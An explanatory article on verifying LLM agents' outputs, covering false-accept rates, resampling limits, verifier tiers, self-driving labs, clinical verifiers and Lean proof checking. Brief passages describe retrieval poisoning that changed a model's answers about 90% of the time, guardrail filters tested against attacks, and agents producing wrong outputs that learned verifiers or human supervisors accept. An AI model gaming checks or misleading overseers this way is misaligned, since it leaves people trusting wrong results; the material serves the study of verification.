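# Verifiable outputs and trust in LLM agents: proof checkers, tests, metrics and LLM judges

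## What does it mean to verify an agent's output?

An LLM agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as code execution or search, to complete a task. People now use agents to write proofs, programs, data analyses and advice, and agents can produce these much faster than anyone can check them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. The company said that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). By the next day it had withdrawn three of the manuscripts because a sign error had broken the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Verifying an output means finding out whether it contains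 such an error before relying on it. How far anyone can do this depends heavily on the kind of output.

Suppose an agent produces a proof in Lean (a formal language whose proofs a machine can check), a patch for a bug in a payments program, and a review of the literature on a drug. Each needs a different kind of check. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every inference in the proof, and if it accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms. For the patch, a developer can run a test suite, which is a finite set of inputs with the behavior expected on each. If every test passes, the program behaved properly on those inputs, but it may still fail on others. For the review, a reader can check whether each cited paper exists and reports what the agent attributes to it. No comparable procedure shows that the agent left out nothing important or weighed the trials fairly. Judging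 that takes someone who knows the field, and two such people may well disagree.

### Terms

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output. It can be a program, a proof checker, a measurement, a person or another model. Ground truth is a correct answer or outcome to compare the output against, fixed independently of the model and the judge. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) sorts verification schemes by where their standard of correctness comes from. Yin does not count a second language model's answer as ground truth because, although it comes from outside the model under test, it is prone to the same mistakes. The result of running a program does qualify, as does a physical measurement.

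A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong output, and complete if it accepts every right one. Neither property is much use alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Usage differs between fields. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for automated theorem provers, defines the terms by the faults a verifier finds. It calls a verifier "complete" if it finds every fault, which is soundness under the definition above.

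Most verifiers outside formal proof are neither sound nor complete, so it helps to measure how often they are right and wrong. The true accept rate, t, is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. The false accept rate, f, is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. A sound verifier has f = 0 and a complete one has t = 1. Measuring either rate requires ground truth for at least a sample of outputs, and ground truth is hard to get in the areas where an easy-to-run verifier would be most useful.

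Some verifiers look for faults, and it is easy to read too much into a pass from one of them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using LLM agents for research in economic theory, describes a protocol in which a second model tries to refute each claim. If it fails, that is evidence for the claim, but it shows only that the attempts made did not turn up a fault. If both models treat a flawed lemma as correct, the protocol would miss the error.

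### Output, process and model

Checking an output is different from checking the process that produced it. If an agent saves its code, its random seeds and a log of its actions, another person can rerun the work and get the same table of results. The rerun shows that the code produced the table, but not whether the code computes what the write-up claims. Unless the log covers every attempt, it is also unclear whether the agent tried forty variants and kept the one with the best-looking results.

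Even the material needed to rerun an agent's work is often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of scientific research, mostly in machine learning. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. The share with any stated method for checking that findings were new was also 38%. The sample is small, and the survey reports that its second coder agreed less often on novelty than on released artifacts, so the novelty figure is less reliable. Yin similarly argues that how mature a process is and how well grounded its verdict is are independent of each other. An organization can document every step and still rely on a model's own assurance for the last one. Process evidence is still useful, because a full log can show that a result was picked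 from many attempts, which inspecting the result alone would seldom reveal.

Trusting a model in general is different from verifying a particular output. A model with a record of 95% right answers is wrong one time in twenty, and you can't tell from the record which answers are wrong. The record also describes past tasks, and the next one may be harder or different. The calculations below use the record as the share of outputs that are right before checking, and t and f to describe the quality of the check.

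### Why checking can be easier than producing

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, which Wei calls the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes trial division, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, and the gap becomes enormous for numbers hundreds of digits long. Similarly, a Sudoku may take half an hour to fill in, but checking the finished grid only means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. This is useful to people who use agents because the check doesn't depend on how the answer was produced, so a correct factorization from an unreliable model is as good as one from a reliable model.

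Mathematicians have not established how deep this asymmetry goes. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solution can be verified quickly can also be solved quickly, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved in late November. If the answer is yes, most of the everyday cases, including Sudoku on large grids, could in principle be solved quickly too, at least in the technical sense of "quickly". Also in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI solved a related algebraic problem by proving that VP and VNP are different. The result concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as long considered a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP.

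In practice, the asymmetry can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with complexity theory. One reason is that putting an output into checkable form can take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a question about points in the plane, its proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that first had to be formalized. Lean's kernel can check those lines easily, but a person or an agent has to write them first.

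A check can also show that an answer is correct without showing that it is complete. Substituting x = 3 into x² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −3 is another. Yin calls this a blind spot of all checks that test only the proposed candidates. The problem is serious for literature reviews, because a reader can confirm all sixty citations without learning about an omitted paper that reverses the conclusion. In algebra, a solver can prove that there are no other roots. Yin argues that open-ended questions about the world, such as medical diagnosis, allow no such proof, because nobody can formally specify everything that might explain a patient's symptoms. Yin admits that the case studies behind this are small, but the argument doesn't depend much on them.

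Forecasts and medical recommendations are clear examples of outputs that are hard to verify, even after the outcome is known. If an agent gives a 70% chance of a recession next year, a company deciding now whether to hire has nothing to check the figure against. A year later there is an outcome, but a single outcome fits a good forecast and a bad one about equally well. Scoring several hundred forecasts is more informative, but it mostly tests the forecaster rather than any one forecast. With a treatment recommendation, the patient takes only one course of treatment, so no one learns how the same patient would have done on the other. A clinical trial can supply averages for similar patients, which are valuable but don't verify the recommendation for this patient.

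### How likely is an accepted output to be right?

A user who receives an accepted output wants to know the chance that it is right. That chance differs from t because it also depends on f and on p, the share of the agent's outputs that are right before checking.

Out of all outputs, a share p is right, and the verifier accepts a fraction t of those, so outputs that are both right and accepted make up pt of the total. A share 1 − p is wrong, and the verifier accepts a fraction f of those, which gives (1 − p)f. Accepted outputs are the sum of the two, and the chance that an accepted output is right is therefore

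pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Here is what the formula gives for 1,000 outputs and a verifier that accepts 90% of right ones (t = 0.9):

| p | f | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Chance that an accepted output is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 180 | 0.8 | 99.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 18 | about 1 | 95% |

The same verifier accepts 90% of right outputs (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). An accepted output is therefore about 69% likely to be right when one output in five is right, but only about 16% likely when one in fifty is. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) puts the rule in a form that is easier to calculate mentally, in which acceptance multiplies the odds of being right by t/f. Here t/f is 9, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49. If t equals f, acceptance doesn't change the odds, and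 if f is zero, every accepted output is right.

When right answers are rare, the chance that an accepted output is right depends mostly on the false-accept rate, f. With p = 0.02 and f = 0.1, raising t from 0.9 to 1 lifts that chance only from 16% to 17%. Keeping t at 0.9 and halving f lifts it to 27%. To reach 90%, the verifier would need an f of about 0.002, which means accepting one in every 500 wrong outputs. Right answers are often rare on the tasks where people most want an agent's help. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to obtain the 372 groups of results behind its October release, or roughly one group for every eleven problems. This figure is not p, since some discarded attempts may have been right and some published ones wrong, but it suggests the range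 of p that a verifier for research mathematics has to handle.

False rejections also do harm, because they discard correct work. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that an agent given a single attempt at each task fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. When an LLM screened the patches and discarded those it judged more likely bad than good, the share of bugs fixed fell to 25.1%, because the LLM discarded correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

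The formula also treats t and f as fixed, but for many verifiers they vary with the difficulty of the task. Iyengar predicted the gain from taking the majority verdict of nine calls to LLM judges instead of using one call, on a set of hard science questions with 64 candidate answers each. The judges' average rates gave a predicted gain of 10 percentage points. The measured gain was 4.8 points, close to the 4.6 from a prediction that let the rates vary by question. This is a reason for some caution about a single t and f quoted for a verifier in general.

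### Sampling until something passes

An agent can use a verifier by generating answers until one passes. This works very well with a sound verifier, because any answer that passes is correct and false rejections only cause delay. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems, asks for formal proofs partly for this reason. In its words, "an accepted proof is a proof", whereas other answer formats lead to both false acceptances and false rejections.

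With an imperfect verifier the agent runs into a ceiling. Write s for pt + (1 − p)f, the chance that a single draw passes. For one task with fixed rates, Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N draws is

[pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)] × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

More draws push the second bracket toward 1 but don't change the first, which is the accepted-output formula and doesn't depend on N. Suppose p = 0.02, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. An answer has passed 71% of the time after ten draws and nearly always after fifty, but the answer the user receives is right only 16% of the time. A batch of fifty draws would contain at least one right answer 64% of the time, but the agent usually doesn't reach it because a wrong answer passes first. False accepts have little effect when runs are short and f is small. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most N times f,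 so ten draws at f = 0.001 lose no more than one percentage point.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had argued for this ceiling two years earlier, when many researchers hoped that cheap models could match expensive ones given enough attempts. They used HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks, with the few tests supplied for each task as the verifier and a much larger hidden set as ground truth. They drew 200 programs per task from each model, gave one point for a correct program, and deducted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed the verifier's tests. At a penalty of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even ignoring computing time, and at a high enough penalty it was zero.

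Later attempts are worse, even though each draw is independent of the last, because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy ones pass early, so an agent still drawing after several rejections is probably facing a hard task, where wrong programs are a larger share of those that pass. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and on each attempt Llama solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. It follows that a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, one that passes on the second 58%, and one that passes on the third 42%.

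Sampling therefore cannot always make up for a weak model. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted attempts are, the weak model cannot catch up using this verifier, no matter how many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in that position relative to GPT-4o, then a leading model. Those models and attempt counts are now dated, but the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any agent whose verifier has an f above zero.

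Whether stronger models produce more false positives depends on how false positives are counted. Stroebl and colleagues (2024) count wrong programs as a share of accepted programs, and report a higher share for weaker models. Iyengar later used the same kind of tests to measure f, the share of wrong programs that are accepted, and found that it rises with a model's strength, from 1.5% for the small Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings hold because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every right program. With these values of f, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against about 3% of the strong model's. The tests miss a larger share of the strong model's mistakes, perhaps because those mistakes are near misses. Since f changes with the model, anyone who measured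 it with last year's model should measure it again for this year's.

Repeating a check on the same answer can make verification more reliable, but the benefit depends on how independent the errors are. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from drawing new answers. If a check errs at most a third of the time, and independently on each run, the majority of N runs errs with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is under 1% for N = 91. LLM judges' errors are not independent. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio of the two rates (t/f) fell slightly. On the hard science questions,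 the judges' mistakes overlapped less and the extra calls helped.

### The claim to test

Ding and colleagues hold that automated discovery is trustworthy exactly when a verifier, rather than the model's own judgment, determines what counts as a result. Extended to everything agents do, the claim to test is that people should trust an agent only where they can verify its output. Few verifiers are sound, so "can verify" has to mean that f is low enough, given the expected share of right answers and the harm from acting on a wrong one.

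## Which application areas have an automatic check?

How low f can be depends on what there is to check an output against. Ding and colleagues arrange the available checks on a ladder of eight tiers, ordered by soundness and by how hard it is for an agent to pass the check without being right:

1. a formal verifier, such as a proof assistant
2. executable tests
3. a physical experiment or a simulator
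4. citation grounding, which compares a claim with the source cited for it
5. a learned or proxy reward, where a trained model or a stand-in score decides
6. a human expert's judgment
7. agreement among several agents, or logs of what they did
8. the model's own judgment

The table maps the main areas onto these tiers, with the tier numbers in brackets.

| Area | What does the checking | What a pass establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
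|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in a proof assistant | The kernel (1) | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
| Software | A test suite (2) | The program behaves as expected on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Machine-learning models that agents build and tune (AutoML) | A score on held-out data (2) | The model scored this well on that data | Whether the search merely fitted that data |
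| Chip design and engineering | A simulator or a geometry program (2–3) | The design meets its specification in the simulated cases | Other cases, and differences between the simulator and the real part |
| Self-driving laboratories | An instrument (3) | This sample gave this reading | What the reading means, and whether it holds for other samples |
| Literature synthesis | Comparison with the cited sources (4) | The source exists and supports the sentence | Omitted studies, and whether the conclusion follows |
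| Clinical prediction | Guidelines and past cases (tier disputed) | The reasoning fits the guidelines, or similar predictions were often right | The outcome for this patient or trial |
| Advice, essays and research ideas | An expert or an LLM judge (6 or 8) | The judge approved | Whether the judge was right |

### Disputed rankings

Yin ranks checks on a different scale, by who supplies the standard and what a pass guarantees. L0 relies on the model's own assessment that its output is right. L1 checks the output against a fixed rule taken from the problem, such as a required format. L2 compares the output with independent ground truth and guarantees only that the proposed answers are right. L3 also guarantees that no answer is missing, for one property such as the solutions of an equation. L4 extends this guarantee to a whole domain. L5 would extend it to any question, which Yin argues is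 impossible. Software tests and laboratory measurements are both at L2, and diagnosis and fact-checking cannot be checked at a higher level.

Both scales rank a proof kernel near the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, but they differ on learned verifiers. Yin puts DiVERSE, a trained model that scores steps of reasoning, at L2 because its training labels came from known answers. Ding and colleagues put learned verifiers in tier 5 because an agent may find wrong outputs that such a model scores highly. Ding's placement is more convincing, since training a model on ground truth doesn't make its verdict on a new output ground truth. Yin also puts reward models at L0 or L1 when listing limitations.

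Ranking human experts below learned rewards is harder to defend. Ding and colleagues argue that the ladder measures a check's independence, and that an agent can mislead a person. But they acknowledge that an agent can mislead a learned reward too, and an expert can ask for another experiment or notice that the task makes no sense. Human review can also miss errors that a simple check catches, however. In Yin's small study of fictional medical cases, a rule that looks for missing laboratory results caught an overconfident diagnosis that human review had marked as correct. How well people check also depends on what they can see. In an experiment Ding and colleagues describe, people supervised a coding agent by looking only at its program's output. No task fully succeeded, because the bugs were in the program's internal state, but the supervisors got the work right once they had information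 from inside the code. A single rank can't represent both an expert who has the code and a week to study it and one who only glances at a chart.

Neither scale gives error rates. Yin tested two LLM-run filters in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for restricting what a chatbot accepts and produces. The input filter stopped every attack in two sets of 30 runs and the output filter stopped none, although both are rated L0. Assigning a level also takes judgment. LLM raters who applied the scale to about 50 verification schemes agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 to 0.84) but less well with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). No independent human raters have tried the scale.

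### Chip design and engineering simulators

An agent that designs a circuit writes it as code in a hardware description language. A simulator computes the circuit's output at each clock tick for a chosen series of inputs, and a test program compares the results with the expected values. This check doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of the design, and a circuit that computes a wrong value on a simulated input fails. However, a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible input pairs, which would take about 585 years to simulate at a billion pairs a second. Engineers therefore set coverage targets, such as the share of the design's branches that the tests must exercise. High coverage shows that the simulation reached most of the circuit, but not that the expected values were right.

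Ding and colleagues describe agents that run such simulations and keep adding tests until they reach a coverage target. One of the systems hides the reference solutions from the agent, which might otherwise copy them. For mechanical parts, a geometry program can measure a design exactly and confirm, say, that a hole is 6 mm wide and 10 mm from the edge. Some systems then ask a model that can read images to judge whatever the measurements leave out, so that part of the check drops from near the top of the ladder to the bottom.

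A simulator accounts only for the physics and conditions that engineers put into it. A bracket can pass every simulated load and still break in use because nobody simulated vibration. The problem is worse when the simulator is a trained model. Such models, called surrogates, can predict weather or the forces between atoms much faster than a full calculation, and some report a confidence figure with each prediction. That figure reflects how accurate the model was on data resembling its training data. If an agent proposes an unusual alloy, the surrogate may be wrong while still reporting high confidence. Rerunning a sample of cases with the full calculation would expose many of these errors, but Ding and colleagues find no standard rule for when an agent must do so.

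Agents that search for physical laws propose equations and keep those that predict data held back from the search. This check shows that an equation predicts well over the measured range, but several different equations may do that. For example, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003 between 0 and 0.5, so noisy measurements in that range couldn't distinguish them, but at x = 3 they give 0.14 and −1.5.

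### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, an instrument measures the result, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. Ding and colleagues give the example of a 2019 system that varied the composition and processing of thin films to improve how well they conduct charge. When the software predicted that a film would do well but the instrument measured a poor value, the measurement overrode the prediction, and persuasive text from a model could not have changed the measured value.

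In more recent laboratories, a language model plans the experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the lab tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making protein outside living cells. The accompanying paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a cost per gram 40% below the previous best and 27% more protein per liter. The protein was a fluorescent one that the field uses as a benchmark, and it cost $422 per gram, according to R&D World. The measured yields are good evidence that these mixtures make this protein more cheaply at the assumed prices, but showing the same for a different protein would take further measurements. If GPT-5 also explains why a mixture worked, the yield doesn't test that explanation, because the mixture could have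 worked for other reasons.

The claim that an experiment succeeded can depend on the software that interprets the measurements as well as on the instrument. The best-known dispute over such a claim concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Models trained on published syntheses propose up to five recipes for a target compound. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, and an X-ray diffractometer records the pattern of peaks that the product's crystals produce. Two machine-learning models infer from the pattern which compounds are present. A program then performs a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of each crystal until the calculated pattern fits the measured one, to estimate how much of each compound is present.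 If the target makes up more than half of the product, the attempt counts as a success. Otherwise, A-Lab tries another recipe. The original paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined these materials and two more that had needed human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new. Their main objection was that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, in which different metals share positions in the crystal at random. The corresponding targets had the same metals in separate, regular positions. A-Lab took its targets from a database that contains only ordered structures, because the calculations behind it can't represent a position that is part one metal and part another. If two metals scatter X-rays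 about equally, diffraction may be unable to tell the ordered compound from the disordered one. Leeman and colleagues also objected to using a good fit to the target as the test, since a mixture of known compounds may fit the pattern just as well. They argued that anyone claiming a new material has to rule out such a mixture.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) gave up the claim of novelty, explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They defended most of the identifications, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes after refining the patterns by hand and finding the other four inconclusive. They dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, so the published result is now 36 of 57 targets. If all four inconclusive cases were failures, the software accepted 4 of the 21 targets that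 the laboratory hadn't made, a false accept rate of 19% per target.

The two sides still disagree about identification, partly because they count successes differently. The A-Lab paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, but Leeman and colleagues hold that this version is often just the known compound. The reanalysis partly answers the objection about mixtures, since Szymanski and colleagues report that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only with the target included. They did the reanalysis themselves, but outside reviewers assessed it. According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, had already conceded in 2023 that a person could do a better refinement, and said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. The remaining result seems to fit that aim, since A-Lab can often make a compound it sets out to make. Its diffractometer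 could not show that the compound was new to science, which required searching what chemists already knew and deciding what counts as a different material.

### Clinical prediction

For a diagnosis, the right answer already exists and a hospital's records often contain it. This makes it possible to measure how well a verifier works on past patients. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, built a verifier, GLEAN, for agents that order examinations and then name a disease. An LLM judge reads each of the agent's steps beside a clinical guideline and gives a rating s between 0 and 1 for how well they agree. GLEAN converts each rating to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), and adds these up over the steps. A rating of 0.9 adds 2.2, a rating of 0.5 adds nothing, and a rating of 0.2 subtracts 1.4. The total, S, then gives the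 probability that the diagnosis is right:

1 / (1 + e^(−(wS + b))).

The numbers w and b come from fitting the formula to past cases with a recorded correct diagnosis. The full version combines several guidelines, gives later steps more weight and gathers more evidence when the probability is uncertain. In one example from the paper, an agent diagnoses acute diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The patient's history fits the guideline, but the physical examination doesn't, so the probability falls to 0.5. It recovers with the laboratory results and rises further after a scan.

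Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on three diseases in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. In more than 94% of comparisons, a right diagnosis scored higher than a wrong one. When the agent produced several diagnoses and GLEAN picked the best, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. The same kind of rating made without a guideline didn't separate right from wrong to a statistically significant degree in a test on 5,000 partly completed cases. So an LLM judge can be useful here, but only with outside knowledge to apply and recorded diagnoses to calibrate it. A hospital with different patients or testing habits would have to recheck the calibration.

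An agent can also check whether there is enough evidence for a diagnosis. Yin used the Alvarado score, an established rule that estimates the risk of appendicitis from eight findings. If a finding is missing, Yin's program calculates the lowest and highest scores still possible. One fictional patient could have scored from 3 to 8, so the program did not support a definite diagnosis. Another could have scored from 7 to 9, which means high risk whatever the missing test shows. The rule applies to only one disease and its accuracy depends on the quality of the studies behind it, but a doctor can see exactly why the program found the evidence insufficient.

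None of these checks works for a clinical trial that hasn't started. Ding and colleagues discuss agents that design trials or predict their outcomes. Only the trial's result can settle such a prediction, but people want the prediction to help them decide whether to run the trial. Developers therefore make these agents show their evidence, so that a reviewer can see which features or studies led to the conclusion. The reviewer may find a bad argument this way, but a good argument can still lead to a wrong prediction, much as an agent can point to a real shadow on a chest X-ray and name the wrong disease. The ladder doesn't handle this well. Ding and colleagues list medicine in tier 3 in their appendix, based on the strongest evidence the field can ever produce, but discuss clinical agents among the weakest tiers in their main text. The lower placement is the relevant one for someone who has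 to act before the trial.

### Literature synthesis

A program can look up whether a cited paper exists, and a match on title, authors and year is strong evidence that it does. Checking whether the paper supports the sentence is harder because it requires comparing the meaning of two texts, and automatic systems usually use another model for this. Ding and colleagues report that even models trained for the job reach an F1 score of only about 80% on AttributionBench, a set of such comparisons. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found.) On another benchmark they cite, models were 92.9% accurate when they worked from abstracts and 83.8% accurate when they had to use the full papers. Citation grounding therefore often depends on the kind of model judgment that ranks at the bottom of the ladder, even though it ranks fairly high itself.

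Attackers can also plant sources for a model to find. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers added a handful of passages to the collection that a model searched before answering, and changed its answers about 90% of the time. A citation check would have passed those answers, because the passages existed and supported them.

A report's conclusion can be false even when every source is honest and every citation is accurate. An agent reviewing a drug can miss unpublished trials that found no benefit, and the trials it does find may have enrolled younger patients than those the drug is for. Tools that check each factual claim in a report separately can't penalize the report for omitting a claim or wording one too vaguely to check. An agent can therefore get a high factual accuracy score by avoiding the difficult part of the question.

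### Different checks within one system

A single report by an agent usually contains several kinds of claim. Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective, runs for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code that produced it. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited code or papers. The scientists confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall, including 85.5% of those based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature. The rate was lowest, at 57.9%, for statements that combined or interpreted results, which can't be settled by rerunning code or looking up a source. The percentages imply that this last group contained only 19 statements, of which 11 were confirmed, so its true rate could plausibly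 be from about 36% to 77%. The company also ran the evaluation on its own product and chose the reports.

For example, in one Kosmos study, the system analyzed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. Its estimates of how much the main chemicals changed matched an earlier human analysis almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Kosmos then concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't establish this, because they recorded only the amount of each chemical at one moment, not the rate at which cells produced it. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the right numbers without revealing that mistake.

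Ding and colleagues argue for this reason that the ladder should rank individual claims rather than whole systems. The next observation tests a telescope agent's choice of where to look, but there may be no test of its account of what a spectrum means. A chip agent may pass a simulator's hidden tests but rely on a vision model to judge its layout. In mathematics, the kernel may accept a proof even though a language model wrote the statement being proved and nobody compared it with the original problem. Readers can easily trust the other claims because one was well checked, especially when all of them appear in the same confidently written report.

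### What systems that do research rely on

Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 research systems and count nine that use their own results to choose the next step. In seven, the choice depends on an internal score or an automated reviewer. The developers of another say it has such a feedback loop, but their released material doesn't show it. Only CAMEO, a materials laboratory from 2020 that predates LLM agents, uses an outside measurement to choose which hypothesis to pursue next. ChatBattery, a newer system for finding battery materials, comes close, but the laboratory tests only its final candidate.

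These counts are uncertain. The figure of nine depends on judging how autonomous each system was, and a second coder, who read only the abstracts for ten of the systems, agreed with the first on just 50% of those judgments. The survey also added CAMEO by hand for contrast, so "one in nine" isn't an estimate of how common outside validation is. It didn't attempt to rerun any of the released code.

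Ding and colleagues conclude that most research by LLM agents relies on the weaker tiers. Their coding of individual systems gives this some support, since 62% of the 26 entries used an LLM as a reviewer and only two used a laboratory or real-world deployment. Their wider tally of the literature supports it less well, because roughly half of the 200 or so works fall in the top three tiers. But they assigned those tiers by the best check available in each area, which a system may not use. The survey also centers on machine-learning research, where a physical test is seldom relevant. OpenAI's protein project, which they did not code, appears to meet the standard that only CAMEO met among the coded systems, since measured yields guided each new round of experiments.

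## What does a proof assistant guarantee?

A proof assistant comes closer than any other verifier in use to never accepting a wrong output. In 2026, agents wrote proofs of famous theorems that ran to tens of millions of lines, and Lean checked them. That year, people and agents also found ways to make Lean accept false statements. How much those failures matter depends on which part of the system failed and on who wrote the proof.

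### How Lean checks a proof

In programming, a type describes what kind of thing an expression stands for. The expression 7 has the type "natural number", and a program that tries to take the square root of a person's name fails a type check before it runs. Lean treats mathematical statements as types too. The terms of such a type are the proofs of the statement, so proving a statement means writing a term that has the right type. Here is a theorem in two lines:

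```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line introduces two statements, p and q, and assumes h, a proof of "p and q". The claim, "q and p", comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof. A proof of "p and q" is a pair made of a proof of p and a proof of q, so h.1 proves p and h.2 proves q, and the second line pairs them in the opposite order. The kernel checks the proof by working out the type of each part. Since h.2 has type q and h.1 has type p, the pair has type "q and p", which matches the claim. Without the swap, the first part would be a proof of p where the claim needs a proof of q, and the check would fail.

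A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that a statement holds for all natural numbers is a function that takes a number and returns a proof of the statement for that number. The kernel can also calculate. In LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, the whole proof of 1 + 1 = 2 is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which the kernel accepts after reducing both sides to 2.

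People rarely write the full term for a serious theorem by hand. They mostly use tactics, small programs that build terms by, for example, simplifying an equation or splitting an argument into cases. An agent writes the same kind of text. Lean translates it into a complete term, and the kernel checks that term the same way regardless of its source. A bug in a tactic or a mistake by an agent can therefore waste a lot of time, but the kernel rejects any wrong term that results. LambdaClass uses the name "de Bruijn criterion" for this separation of the verifier from whatever generates the proof.

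### What a user still has to trust

A user has to trust both the kernel and the axioms. A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept an invalid proof, and Lean accepts the axioms without proof. Lean's main library, Mathlib, uses three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second provides an element of any nonempty collection, without a rule for choosing it. The third allows related objects to be treated as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

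Mathematicians have good reason to think that this foundation is consistent. Lean uses a version of the type theory studied in a 1997 paper by Werner, which Hales (2026) cites in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into this type theory, and one dialect of the type theory back into set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that dialect would therefore produce one in the extended set theory, which would be an enormous surprise.

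The kernel is also a program, so its result depends on the compiler, the runtime (the code that manages memory while it runs) and the hardware. Rerunning the check on another machine easily deals with a random hardware error, but software errors come back on every run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that feeding random inputs to a compression program verified in Lean exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime. Lean also uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic on very large numbers. According to Lean's August 2026 release notes, older versions of GMP had bugs that could give wrong results in rare cases, and some official copies of Lean still contained one of those versions.

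Authors can also leave gaps on purpose. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and *The Math Is Haunted* (overreacted, 2025) introduces it with a theorem that 2 = 2 whose entire proof is `sorry`. Lean accepts this with a warning so that an author can sketch an argument and fill it in later, but it would accept 2 = 3 in the same way. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and a `sorry` in any of those proofs appears as an extra entry. Even for a million-line proof, a reader can check for such gaps by confirming that the list contains no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

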